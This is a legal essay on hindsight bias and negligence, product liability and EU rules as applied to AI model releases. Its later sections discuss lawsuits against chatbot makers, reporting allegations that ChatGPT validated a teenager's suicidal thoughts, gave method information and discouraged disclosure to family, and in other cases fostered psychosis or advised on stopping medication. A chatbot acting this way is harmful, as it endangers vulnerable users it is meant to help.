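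Unlike jurors in a real trial, the students decided alone, and nobody told them that the bakery had to prove its case. Some of the gap between the groups may also have arisen because one group was planning and the other was assigning blame. Kamin and Rachlinski doubt this explanation, since both groups had to apply the same threshold and the trial group also estimated a higher chance of a flood.

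Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne found a similar gap in 1999 when they asked mock jurors about a railway that kept running trains on a track already declared hazardous. *Hindsight Evidence*, a Columbia Law Review essay surveying this research, reports that a third of the jurors who knew of no accident thought the railway should stop, while two-thirds of those who knew that a train had crashed called the railway reckless, a harsher judgment than saying it should have stopped.

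Knowledge of the outcome mattered less when most people already agreed. In one study, 9 percent of participants judged a therapist negligent when they did not know what the patient went on to do, and 24 percent did when they knew the patient had become violent. The increase was large, but most people still sided with the therapist. The danger of hindsight bias is therefore greatest in close cases, and a dispute over whether a developer tested a new model enough could easily be one. Bigus and Georgiou, writing in the accounting journal Abacus, also report that in negligence experiments up to 2021, people who knew about the harm generally found it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent.

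### Are judges better at it?

Knowing the outcome seems to affect professional judges somewhat less than mock jurors, though the studies disagree. When judges considered the railway case, 15 percent ruled against the railway in foresight and 25 percent in hindsight. The difference was not statistically significant, but it might have been with a larger sample.

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich reported in 2001 that federal magistrate judges who knew how an appeal had ended overestimated how well they could have predicted the outcome. The same researchers later asked 900 judges whether the police had been justified in carrying out a search, and knowing what the police had found did not affect their rulings. But in another study, administrative law judges who learned that a Black teenager detained by a shop had stolen nothing were more likely to decide that the shop had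 detained him because of his race.

Judges decided the Janes and Rousseau cases without a jury and wrote opinions that an appeals court could review. If tort law adopts the trust rule's bar on hindsight, the bar may work less well in AI cases than it has in trust cases, even with identical wording, because juries hear many American injury claims and usually give no reasons.

### Do warnings work?

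Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge warn one group of trial participants about hindsight. He told them to consider how events could have turned out differently, and reminded them of this before they decided. The warning made almost no difference. Of those who heard it, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

A lawyer's argument has sometimes worked better. *Hindsight Evidence* describes an experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington in which 29 percent of participants who didn't know the outcome found a company's board negligent, compared with 57 percent of those who did. The latter figure fell to 37 percent when the defence lawyer urged participants not to become "Monday-morning quarterbacks" and drew their attention back to the time before the outcome. Among people in the railway study who knew of the accident, 59 percent of those who heard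 closing arguments favoured punitive damages, compared with 74 percent of those who didn't.

The most reliable remedy for hindsight bias seems to be having people consider other ways events could have unfolded. Participants who write down these alternatives usually show much less bias. Courts could add this exercise to a verdict form, but asking for too many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of them conclude that the outcome was inevitable.

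Asking people first how likely an outcome looks now, and then how likely it would have looked beforehand, may also reduce hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first put its probability at about 59 percent on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge as if in foresight, their estimates fell to 49 percent, a drop as large as the usual bias. Perhaps some of the apparent bias arises because people report how likely the event looks now. Nobody in that experiment had to blame anyone, so the result may not apply to a jury that has just heard from a grieving family.

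Courts can also split a trial so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the extent of the damage. But the jurors will normally still know that something went wrong, because otherwise there would be no lawsuit.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

It is not always a mistake to revise an estimate after learning the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour, so the chance of drawing blue next is 50 percent. If the fifth ball is blue, it is correct to think that the urn probably contains more blue balls than red. (If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance of blue is now about 57 percent.)

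A juror could reason about the Duluth flood in the same way. Suppose a juror thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 4 percent or 14 percent. The average is 9 percent, so the juror would not hire the operator. A flood in the bridge's first winter makes the higher figure more likely and raises the average to about 12 percent, which is enough to hold the city liable. The statistics are sound, but the legal test is what the city could have concluded from the information it had when it made its decision. The juror had already heard all of that information in the testimony, and the flood added nothing to it.

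Real juries rarely know everything the defendant knew, and the outcome may help them infer what they are missing. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver had seemed to reach quickly for a weapon, but the driver was unarmed. A majority of the federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear that he was unarmed, because the officer could not have known it. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. They had a good point, since an unarmed man has less reason to move as if drawing a gun.

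Once the size of the risk is clear, however, a court cannot learn from the outcome how much risk is acceptable. In the essay's example, a father bets half of his children's money on black at roulette. He has a 52.6 percent chance of losing it, and the bet is equally imprudent whether he wins or loses.

### How much does harm prove?

The strength of an outcome as evidence depends on how much more often it follows careless decisions than careful ones. Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 decisions, 200 are careless and 800 are careful.

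| Type of decision | Chance of harm or loss if careless | Chance if careful | Bad outcomes per 1,000 decisions | Share of bad outcomes due to careless decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI release, where care prevents most harm | 10% | 1% | 20 careless, 8 careful | 71% |
| AI release, where care prevents little harm | 10% | 9% | 20 careless, 72 careful | 22% |
| Trust investment | 45% | 40% | 90 careless, 320 careful | 22% |

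(The last column gives the share of bad outcomes that followed careless decisions, whether or not the carelessness caused them.)

In the first case, a court that knows only that harm occurred should raise its estimate of the chance of carelessness from 20 percent to 71 percent, which is above the 50 percent a claimant normally needs in a civil case. In the other two cases the estimate barely changes. The investment figures help explain why trust law can exclude hindsight without losing much useful evidence. Prudent investors often lose money too, so a loss is only weak evidence that the person who chose the shares was careless.

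With these assumptions, a release that led to harm is more likely than not to have been careless only if harm is more than four times as common after careless decisions as after careful ones. If only 5 percent of releases are careless, and harm still follows 10 percent of careless releases and 1 percent of careful ones, the chance that a harmful release was careless is about 34 percent. Nobody has reliable figures for these rates in AI releases, so a court would rely on rough impressions.

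The size and type of the harm can provide more information. *Hindsight Evidence* compares advisers who each recommend a supposedly safe investment. A loss of 2 percent is only weak evidence of bad advice, but a loss of 99 percent suggests a serious problem, perhaps even fraud. A fatal heart attack after surgery is a worse result than a surgical sponge left inside the patient, but the sponge is stronger evidence of carelessness because careful surgical teams almost never leave one behind.

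### One release, millions of conversations

The essay notes that drivers who collide while changing lanes are much more likely to have been careless than drivers who change lanes in general. Each driver ran a small risk by changing lanes once. AI releases differ from these examples because users may have hundreds of millions of conversations with a model after a single release decision.

Suppose a carefully released model goes badly wrong once in ten million conversations, and a carelessly released one goes wrong ten times as often. Over 100 million conversations, the careful developer should expect about 10 victims and the careless one about 100. Either way, there will almost certainly be someone with a reason to sue, so learning that a victim exists barely changes the original 20 percent chance that the developer was careless. The number of victims per conversation would be much better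 evidence, but the developer usually holds the usage records.

Retesting could provide better evidence still. If the developer has kept a copy of the model and its safeguards, experts can repeat the harmful conversation many times and measure how often the model responds in the same way. They cannot rerun the movement of Kodak's share price in 1973. If half of the repetitions go wrong, the fault existed on the day of release and a fairly ordinary test on that subject would probably have exposed it, whereas testing would probably have missed a fault that appears once in a million repetitions. But the experts know which conversation to repeat only because it ended badly, so their result cannot settle whether the developer should have thought of trying it.

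### The malfunction inference

Negligence law already treats some outcomes as evidence of negligence. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may find a defendant negligent without knowing what the defendant did wrong, if that type of accident ordinarily happens because someone was careless. English judges first applied it in 1863, in the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse. American courts have applied it to sponges left in patients after surgery and to cars that ran off empty roads.

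Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to develop a rule for AI cases. If a claimant shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, the judge should let the case go to the jury, and the jury should be free to find the developer careless without further evidence. Many states have a similar rule in product liability law, where a clear malfunction can serve as evidence of a defect.

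Ramakrishnan proposes two definitions of a malfunction. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a human did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or other people. A model that encourages a user to commit suicide, or confirms a user's delusion that relatives are plotting murder, would be malfunctioning under both definitions.

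Not every harmful answer would count as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a model that he is researching AI liability, asks how it might respond to a depressed person, and then uses the information to kill himself. In another example, a medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Ramakrishnan uses both examples to argue against strict liability, which could discourage developers from offering useful services. They also show that whether a model malfunctioned depends on how it behaved, since a death alone does not prove that it did anything clearly wrong.

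The main practical argument for the inference is that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses. Most of the expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside testers used to work there or depend on the companies for access to their models. Even a claimant with all the internal documents may have nobody who can explain them to a jury. In a related approach, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) develop ways to use an AI system's operating characteristics as a proxy for human fault.

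The comparison with a surgical sponge is still uncertain. Courts accept the sponge as proof of carelessness because they believe careful surgical teams almost never leave one behind, but it is less clear how often careful developers' models encourage suicide. If even the best models do so on rare occasions, one such transcript shows that the model failed but not that its developer was careless. The inference of carelessness is much stronger if other developers' models almost never fail in this way, or if retesting shows that the model fails easily.

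The definition of a malfunction also affects what developers build. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns of a "perfection tax". If any departure from the developer's intention counts as a malfunction, the developer is liable for every harmful message that gets past its safety filter. It could therefore face more liability with an imperfect safeguard than with none. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system was more dangerous than consumers expected after an adequate warning. He is writing about strict liability, but a negligence inference needs a similar limit.

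### Can the inference coexist with a bar on hindsight?

The inference of carelessness that Ramakrishnan would allow from a malfunction fits the ordinary trust rule, under which a later event may help prove what the facts were at the time. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer was careless when it released the model, and the malfunction would be one piece of evidence. The developer could answer with its test results, its reasons for choosing the safeguards, and evidence that careful rivals had the same problem. The inference would also give the developer a reason to produce those records.

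But the inference would invite jurors to reason from the outcome, and the psychological experiments suggest they already do this too readily in close cases. A judge could reduce this danger by first deciding whether careful developers' systems rarely fail in this way, and by requiring the jury to decide separately what the developer could have known. If the judge treats any shocking result as a malfunction, the bar on hindsight will have little effect.

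A legislature could go further and require the developer to disprove carelessness once the claimant has shown a malfunction. The court would still judge how the developer behaved at the time, so this rule too is formally compatible with the bar. But the developer would lose whenever the evidence was missing or evenly balanced. If care makes as little difference as in the second row of the table, and the records don't show whether the developer was careful, it would have to pay even though there was a 78 percent chance that it had been careful. In *Tatum*, the pension case about the Nabisco shares, the burden moved to the defendant only after the employees had proved that its process was careless, whereas under this rule the model's behaviour alone would move it.

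Shifting the burden of proof to the developer is easier to defend when the developer has destroyed or never kept the relevant records, because the claimant cannot replace them. The same is true of malfunctions that careful developers almost always prevent. If the burden shifted for every harmful output, developers would often have to pay just because harm occurred, which a bar on hindsight is supposed to prevent.

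The wording of the bar would also matter, because a clause like New Hampshire's might rule out even the weaker inference. To keep that inference, a legislature would need to state that a court may consider how a system malfunctioned as evidence of what the developer did before release, but may not treat the harm itself as proof of carelessness.

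## What knowledge does present law hold AI developers to?

A bar on hindsight for AI releases would apply alongside existing law. Under some current rules, only what people could have known at release matters, while under others, what they learned later matters too. The rules also differ on whose knowledge matters, and the developer's staff may have known much less than a careful rival or the best-informed scientist in the field.

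### Negligence

Negligence is the most general of these rules. A developer owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who never used its product, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Courts judge each decision as of the day the developer made it, so a careful launch does not excuse ignoring later reports of harm.

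According to *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), the standard is objective. Everyone who builds models, from the unpaid hobbyist to the paid expert, must know what a reasonably prudent builder would know, and ignorance of a common technique is no excuse. But a reasonable developer need not use research that is not yet established in practice. The law treats a defendant as knowing what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Actual knowledge counts too, so a developer whose own tests exposed a danger cannot defend itself by showing that no rival had noticed it.

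Choi also considers the more lenient "customary care" standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows a recognised school of practice is not negligent, even if most doctors would disagree with the treatment. Choi thinks this approach arguably suits AI better while methods are changing so fast, but it would let the leading companies set their own standard.

A developer can be liable for an injury without having foreseen exactly how it would happen, as long as it should have foreseen that general kind of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They consider this at least arguably foreseeable, even though nobody at the company predicted it. AI companies that have publicly warned about misuse of their models will also find it harder to call such misuse unforeseeable.

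The same article calls foreseeability "nebulous and pliable". Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. Almost any developer could foresee that a chatbot might give bad medical advice, but few could foresee that it would recommend a particular poisonous plant to a particular user. After an accident, a court can make the harm look foreseeable by choosing the broad description, even if it considers only what the developer knew at the time.

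*Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026) is a practising lawyer's article for compliance staff. Och expects developers to complain that claimants are imposing standards in hindsight, and claimants to quote the developers' own safety policies as evidence of what reasonable care required. Och adds that courts often decide cases years after the events, and that a harm nobody could foresee one year may be foreseeable the next.

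### The Hand formula

The best-known way to work out what reasonable care requires comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was away. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the 1932 case about the tugboat without a working radio, compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Economists now usually compare the cost of the precaution with the amount by which it reduces the expected harm:

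Precaution required if: cost < (chance of harm without it − chance with it) × size of harm

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on extra tests and safeguards before release, which would cut the chance that the model causes $2 billion of harm from 0.8 percent to 0.2 percent. These precautions would reduce expected harm by 0.6 percent of $2 billion, or $12 million, which is less than they cost. A developer that skips them is not negligent under the formula, even if the harm then happens.

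If the precaution instead cuts the chance from 8 percent to 2 percent, it is worth $120 million, and reasonable care requires it.

Suppose the original risk was 0.8 percent, but the harm occurred and a juror treats it as having been certain. If the juror also assumes, as before, that the precaution would have removed three-quarters of the risk, the precaution seems worth $1.5 billion, or 75 times its cost, and the developer would lose even though its choice was reasonable.

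A much smaller error can have the same effect. In this example, the precaution becomes worth taking once the original risk exceeds about 1.3 percent. A juror who in hindsight puts the risk at 1.5 percent instead of 0.8 percent would therefore reach the wrong verdict without believing that the harm was likely.

In real cases, judges usually tell jurors to decide what reasonable care required without giving them a formula, and nobody has reliable probabilities for most harms from AI. The cost of a precaution can also include what the public loses while it waits for a useful product. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives partly because it takes better account of benefits to people outside the company. In the example with the higher risk, suppose the extra tests would delay the release and cost the public $150 million in lost benefits. The tests would then cost $170 million in total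 and be worth only $120 million, so the developer could reasonably go ahead without them. Because a developer would have a motive to exaggerate the lost benefits, a court would need to see how the developer had estimated them before the release.

### Product liability in most states

People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving negligence, under a rule called strict liability. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, the American Law Institute's Third Restatement of product liability law, published in 1998, kept strict liability for manufacturing defects, which are flaws in individual copies, but adopted a lower "reasonably safe" standard for designs and warnings. Since a developer normally gives all its users the same model, most claims about AI will concern a design defect or a missing warning.

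Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks. The test applies as of "the time of sale or distribution" (Open Casebook, *Products Liability*). The claimant need not build a prototype, and the alternative need not have been on the market. But an expert must be able to testify that the maker could reasonably have adopted it when it sold the product, according to FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions*. So a safety filter invented a year after a model's release would not prove that the model had been defective.

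The court must also consider how the alternative would affect overall safety. A filter that ended every conversation about suicide might have prevented one death, but it might also have cut off other users looking for help.

All this is close to negligence, and Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability law. It is less clear whether that law applies to AI models at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts had usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical product. Choi adds that a model may look more like a service if its developer continually manages it behind the scenes.

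*Garcia v. Character Technologies* made that obstacle look smaller. Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on its app. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, including negligence and product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what the company knew or should have known. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury could decide that.

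Ramakrishnan lists *Garcia*, *Raine v. OpenAI* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI* among the first major group of tort suits over general-purpose models. *Raine* and *Shamblin* were filed in California's state courts, which the Florida ruling does not bind. California also has its own rules on design defects, which leave more room for hindsight than the Restatement does.

### Barker and California's use of hindsight

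In August 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site at the University of California at Santa Cruz. The loader was like a very large forklift. He was raising a load of lumber on steeply sloping ground when other workers thought it was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him.

Barker argued that the loader should have had a roll bar, seat belts and outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground). The maker's experts answered that the loader did not need outriggers on the terrain it was meant for, and that a seat belt would make it harder to escape in an emergency. The jury found for the maker, 10 to 2.

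In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California overturned a verdict because the trial judge had told jurors that a loader's design was defective only if it was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use". The court replaced this requirement with two tests, and a claimant can win under either. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the second, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits were greater.

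Under the second test, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. These are much the same factors as in the Hand formula. But the California court held that a product can fail the test if "through hindsight" the jury finds "excessive preventable danger" in its design, and that a maker may be liable even if it acted as a reasonably prudent manufacturer would have. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, by contrast, forbids judging a trustee's decision by hindsight.

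Hindsight in *Barker* probably means that jurors weigh probabilities using the best information available at trial. It can hardly mean that they treat the accident as certain, because almost any design would then fail under the Hand formula, and the court did not want to make manufacturers into insurers. Even under the first reading, the maker could be liable for a risk that nobody could have known about when it sold the product.

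### Risks that nobody could have known about

A court imputes knowledge to a maker when it treats the maker as if it had known something that nobody could have discovered at the time. This goes further than constructive knowledge, and American courts have debated it mainly in cases about warnings.

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected asbestos product manufacturers' defence that science could not have revealed the danger when they sold their products. The court made them liable for failing to warn of dangers that, in words the New Jersey Courts quoted in 2020, "were undiscoverable at the time".

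Two years later, in *Feldman v Lederle* (1984), the same court, the Supreme Court of New Jersey, retreated. The case concerned Declomycin, an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. The company argued that nobody had known of this side effect when it issued its literature on the drug. According to a digest of the case, ELR's *Feldman v. Lederle Labs*, doctors began to complain in mid-1963 and the company was including warnings by the end of that year. The court held that the maker's knowledge should generally be judged as of the time it distributed the drug, but it required the maker to prove that it could not reasonably have obtained the information earlier. That compromise would suit AI cases well, because an injured user can rarely find out when a developer could first have discovered a fault.

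California reached a similar position in two steps. *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) concerned DES, a drug women had taken to prevent miscarriages. Their daughters blamed it for injuries they suffered before birth. The California Supreme Court refused to apply the *Barker* tests to prescription drugs, and held that drug makers need warn only of dangers they knew about or that science could have revealed when they distributed the drug.

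Justice Stanley Mosk feared that broader liability would delay valuable drugs or make them unaffordable. He cited a childhood vaccine whose price rose from 11 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, including $8 set aside for insurance. But he acknowledged that almost every state already judged drug makers by a standard much like negligence when this happened. The example shows that lawsuits can raise prices even where the law does not hold makers responsible for risks they could not have known about.

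AI developers might ask for the same exemption, but *Brown* does not fit them well. Mosk distinguished drugs, which can save lives, from products that make work easier or give pleasure, and a general-purpose model can do all of these. He also refused to sort drugs by importance case by case, because makers would not know in advance which rule applied to them. Doctors normally pass on a drug company's warnings to patients, whereas most people use a chatbot without an expert to advise them.

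The second step was *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), brought by an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard. The Supreme Court of California extended the knowledge requirement for warnings to products in general. Makers must warn of risks that were known or knowable given the best prevailing scientific knowledge when they distributed the product.

The *Anderson* rule is still stricter than negligence. The court gave the example of a company whose own tests contradict the findings of other scientists. Such a company might reasonably decide not to warn, and so avoid liability for negligence, but it would still be liable under the rule. An AI developer whose own tests found nothing wrong could therefore be liable if outside researchers had already established the danger. One obscure paper might not be enough, because the court referred to knowledge that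 was "generally recognized and prevailing".

Massachusetts made a similar change in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), a case about silicone breast implants. The state's highest court, which had decided the Amory case 168 years earlier, acknowledged that Massachusetts was among "a distinct minority" of states that judged warnings in hindsight. It abandoned that approach, reasoning that the law aims "to induce conduct that is capable of being performed" and that nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. Makers must now warn of risks that were reasonably foreseeable when they sold the product or that reasonable testing would have revealed. The defendants remained liable because the jury had also found them negligent.

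*Anderson* was about warnings, and the majority left open whether unknowable risks count in California design claims. Justice Allen Broussard, who agreed with the result, wrote that a maker's ignorance may be irrelevant under the consumer expectations test. Mosk, in a separate opinion, quoted a lower appeals court, which wrote in 1985 that when jurors weigh risks against benefits, courts in effect "impute to the manufacturer defendant current scientific knowledge of the risk".

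If that is right, the two versions of the Hand example could both describe the same release. Suppose the best estimate at launch was that the precaution would cut the risk from 0.8 percent to 0.2 percent, but by trial, records of millions of conversations show that the true figures were 8 percent and 2 percent. Under negligence, which uses the launch estimate, the precaution was worth $12 million and the developer wins. If the law imputes the knowledge available at trial to the developer, the precaution was worth $120 million and the developer loses. The second result comes from the legal rule, not from hindsight bias, because neither calculation treats the harm as certain.

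### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while the old law still applies to earlier ones. It expressly includes software, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Member states must write these rules into their own law.

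Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person need not prove that the developer was careless. A court considers how people could be expected to use the product, how its ability to keep learning might affect it, and whether it has been recalled. A developer that withdraws a model after an accident may therefore create evidence against itself. But a product is not defective merely because a better version came out later.

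The claimant must normally prove the defect, but the directive makes this easier in several situations. For instance, the court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, though the developer can try to disprove it. Ramakrishnan would similarly let American juries infer carelessness.

The main protection against hindsight is the development-risk defence. A developer avoids liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive's preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. This is harder for a developer to meet than the negligence test, because a reasonable company could easily have missed available research.

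In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the equivalent defence in the 1985 law in much the same way. An adviser to the court gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. AI developers will seldom have that excuse, because AI research usually appears online and in English. They would have a better excuse for not knowing about an unpublished discovery inside a rival laboratory.

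The date for judging a developer's knowledge also differs from that in the American rules. The defence refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Control includes the ability to supply software updates, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it long after launch. The developer also cannot escape liability by showing that a fault arose after launch if the fault came from an update or the lack of a necessary one.

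Suppose a developer launches such a model in February 2027. In May, researchers publish a method for showing that very long conversations weaken its safeguards, and in July a user is hurt during one. Under negligence law, the court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have learned of the problem and fixed it within two months. Under the directive, the development-risk defence would probably fail, because the defect became discoverable while the developer still controlled the model.

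If the user had been hurt in April, the answer would be less certain. The developer still controlled the model in May, when the defect became discoverable, and the directive does not expressly exclude knowledge that emerged after the injury. A court probably should exclude it, since research published in May could not have prevented an injury in April.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, but it can offer those people a new version. Courts will have to decide whether that counts as the ability to supply updates.

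Member states can also remove the defence. They may keep existing rules that make companies liable even for defects nobody could have discovered, if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific categories of product, if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. A country could therefore try to make developers liable for undiscoverable defects in certain AI systems.

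### What would a prudence standard add?

| Rule | Date that fixes the knowledge | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust law's prudence standard | Each decision or action | A prudent trustee, with any special skill this trustee has |
| Negligence | Each decision or action | A reasonable developer, plus what this developer actually knew |
| Third Restatement, designs and warnings | Sale or distribution | A reasonable maker |
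| California, warnings | Distribution | The best prevailing science |
| California, consumer expectations | Probably none | Probably nobody's; users' expectations of safety decide |
| California, risks against benefits | Possibly the trial | Possibly today's science |
| EU, with the development-risk defence | Release, or later while the developer keeps control | The most advanced accessible science |
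| EU, where a state removes the defence | None | Nobody's |

A prudence standard would add very little to negligence law, which already judges developers by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. It would add only an explicit bar on hindsight and a list of required steps, like those in the Uniform Prudent Investor Act. The list would probably help more, since a judge's warning about hindsight may have little effect, while a list gives courts specific things to look for in the developer's records from before the release.

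The standard would make a much bigger difference if it replaced product liability. In California, it could protect a careful developer that would otherwise lose under either of the *Barker* tests. Injured people would lose those tests, including the rule that makes the developer prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks. If a legislature added a prudence standard to negligence law alone, claimants could rely on product liability instead.

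European countries do not have that choice for claims under the directive, which forbids more lenient national rules unless it expressly allows them. They could use a prudence standard in their ordinary negligence law, but a developer that met it could still be liable for a defective model.

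## How would a prudence review of a model release work?

The best argument for judging AI releases by prudence is that it spares developers who decided carefully but were unlucky from damages they would owe under strict liability. A developer that skipped sensible tests would still have to pay if those tests would have prevented the injury.

Luck would not protect a careless developer either. A company might release several poorly tested models without serious harm and then cite that history as proof that its methods work. The *First Amended Complaint* filed by the law firm Edelson PC against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quotes the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Asked in April 2025 about the departure of safety researchers, he replied, "I would really point to our track record." A good record over a very large number of conversations is some evidence of care. But the court in the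 pension case about US Airways shares held that hindsight may not count in a fiduciary's favour, so a court reviewing a release would still examine how the developer had tested the model that did the harm.

The standard also gives developers a reason to investigate and keep records in a field with few settled rules. A court can examine whether the developer asked sensible questions, what answers it got and who weighed them, even though nobody can say how many weeks of testing are enough for a new model. However, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating risks at all.

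### Six steps

No court appears to have set out a prudence review for AI, but the trust cases suggest how one could proceed.

1. Identify the decision, who made it and on what date. A launch, an update and a choice to leave a model unchanged are separate decisions.
2. List what the developer knew on that date, including test results, staff objections, complaints about earlier versions and research its staff had read.
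3. Ask what a reasonable inquiry would have added. For each missing test, the court needs to know what it would have cost, how long it would have taken and what it would probably have found.
4. List the developer's options. It could usually have delayed the release, opened it to a small group first, added safeguards or kept the model back.
5. Compare the developer's choice with what a prudent developer of similar skill would have done with the same information.
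6. Treat each later warning as the start of a new decision, and repeat the steps from that date.

If the developer fails this comparison, the court still has to ask whether a prudent decision would have prevented the injury, and then how much the developer owes.

Two of OpenAI's release decisions about GPT-4o show how the steps might work. The first was to launch the model in ChatGPT in May 2024, and the facts of that launch are in dispute in court. The second was to release an update in April 2025, and OpenAI itself has described what went wrong with it.

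### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later wrote to it about his distress. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. They claim negligence and strict product liability.

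OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the original complaint quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

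The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a single judge could take charge of them. Five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for grouping involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August Ethan Schulman, the judge now handling the cases, approved a team of lawyers to lead the claimants' side, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

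More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight by state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. They also describe four private suits in San Francisco, which the lawyers expect to join the grouped cases. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately.

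The newer suits cover other kinds of harm. Two claimants allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis (Gibson, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A court would have to review the same release separately for each kind of harm, because a developer might test answers about suicide carefully and answers about medicines hardly at all.

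### The launch of May 2024

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on May 14. They say the company then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The complaint attributes the one-week figure to unspecified "reports" and quotes an unnamed employee who said that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

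Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegation about the week and quotes the same employee, so it adds little independent evidence.

OpenAI says GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This may contradict the Raines less directly than it seems to, because their complaint attributes the admission that testing was "squeezed" to OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks. A company could rush its tests of whether a model helps users make biological weapons and still check carefully how the model answers someone in despair. The court would need to find out which tests were shortened, since a shortened weapons test would have no connection with Adam's death.

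The launch date is easy to establish, but Altman allegedly chose it in an earlier decision. Companies routinely choose a date before testing is complete, and doing so isn't careless in itself. It becomes careless if a bad result could no longer stop the launch, so the court would want to know who had the power to postpone and whether they would have used it.

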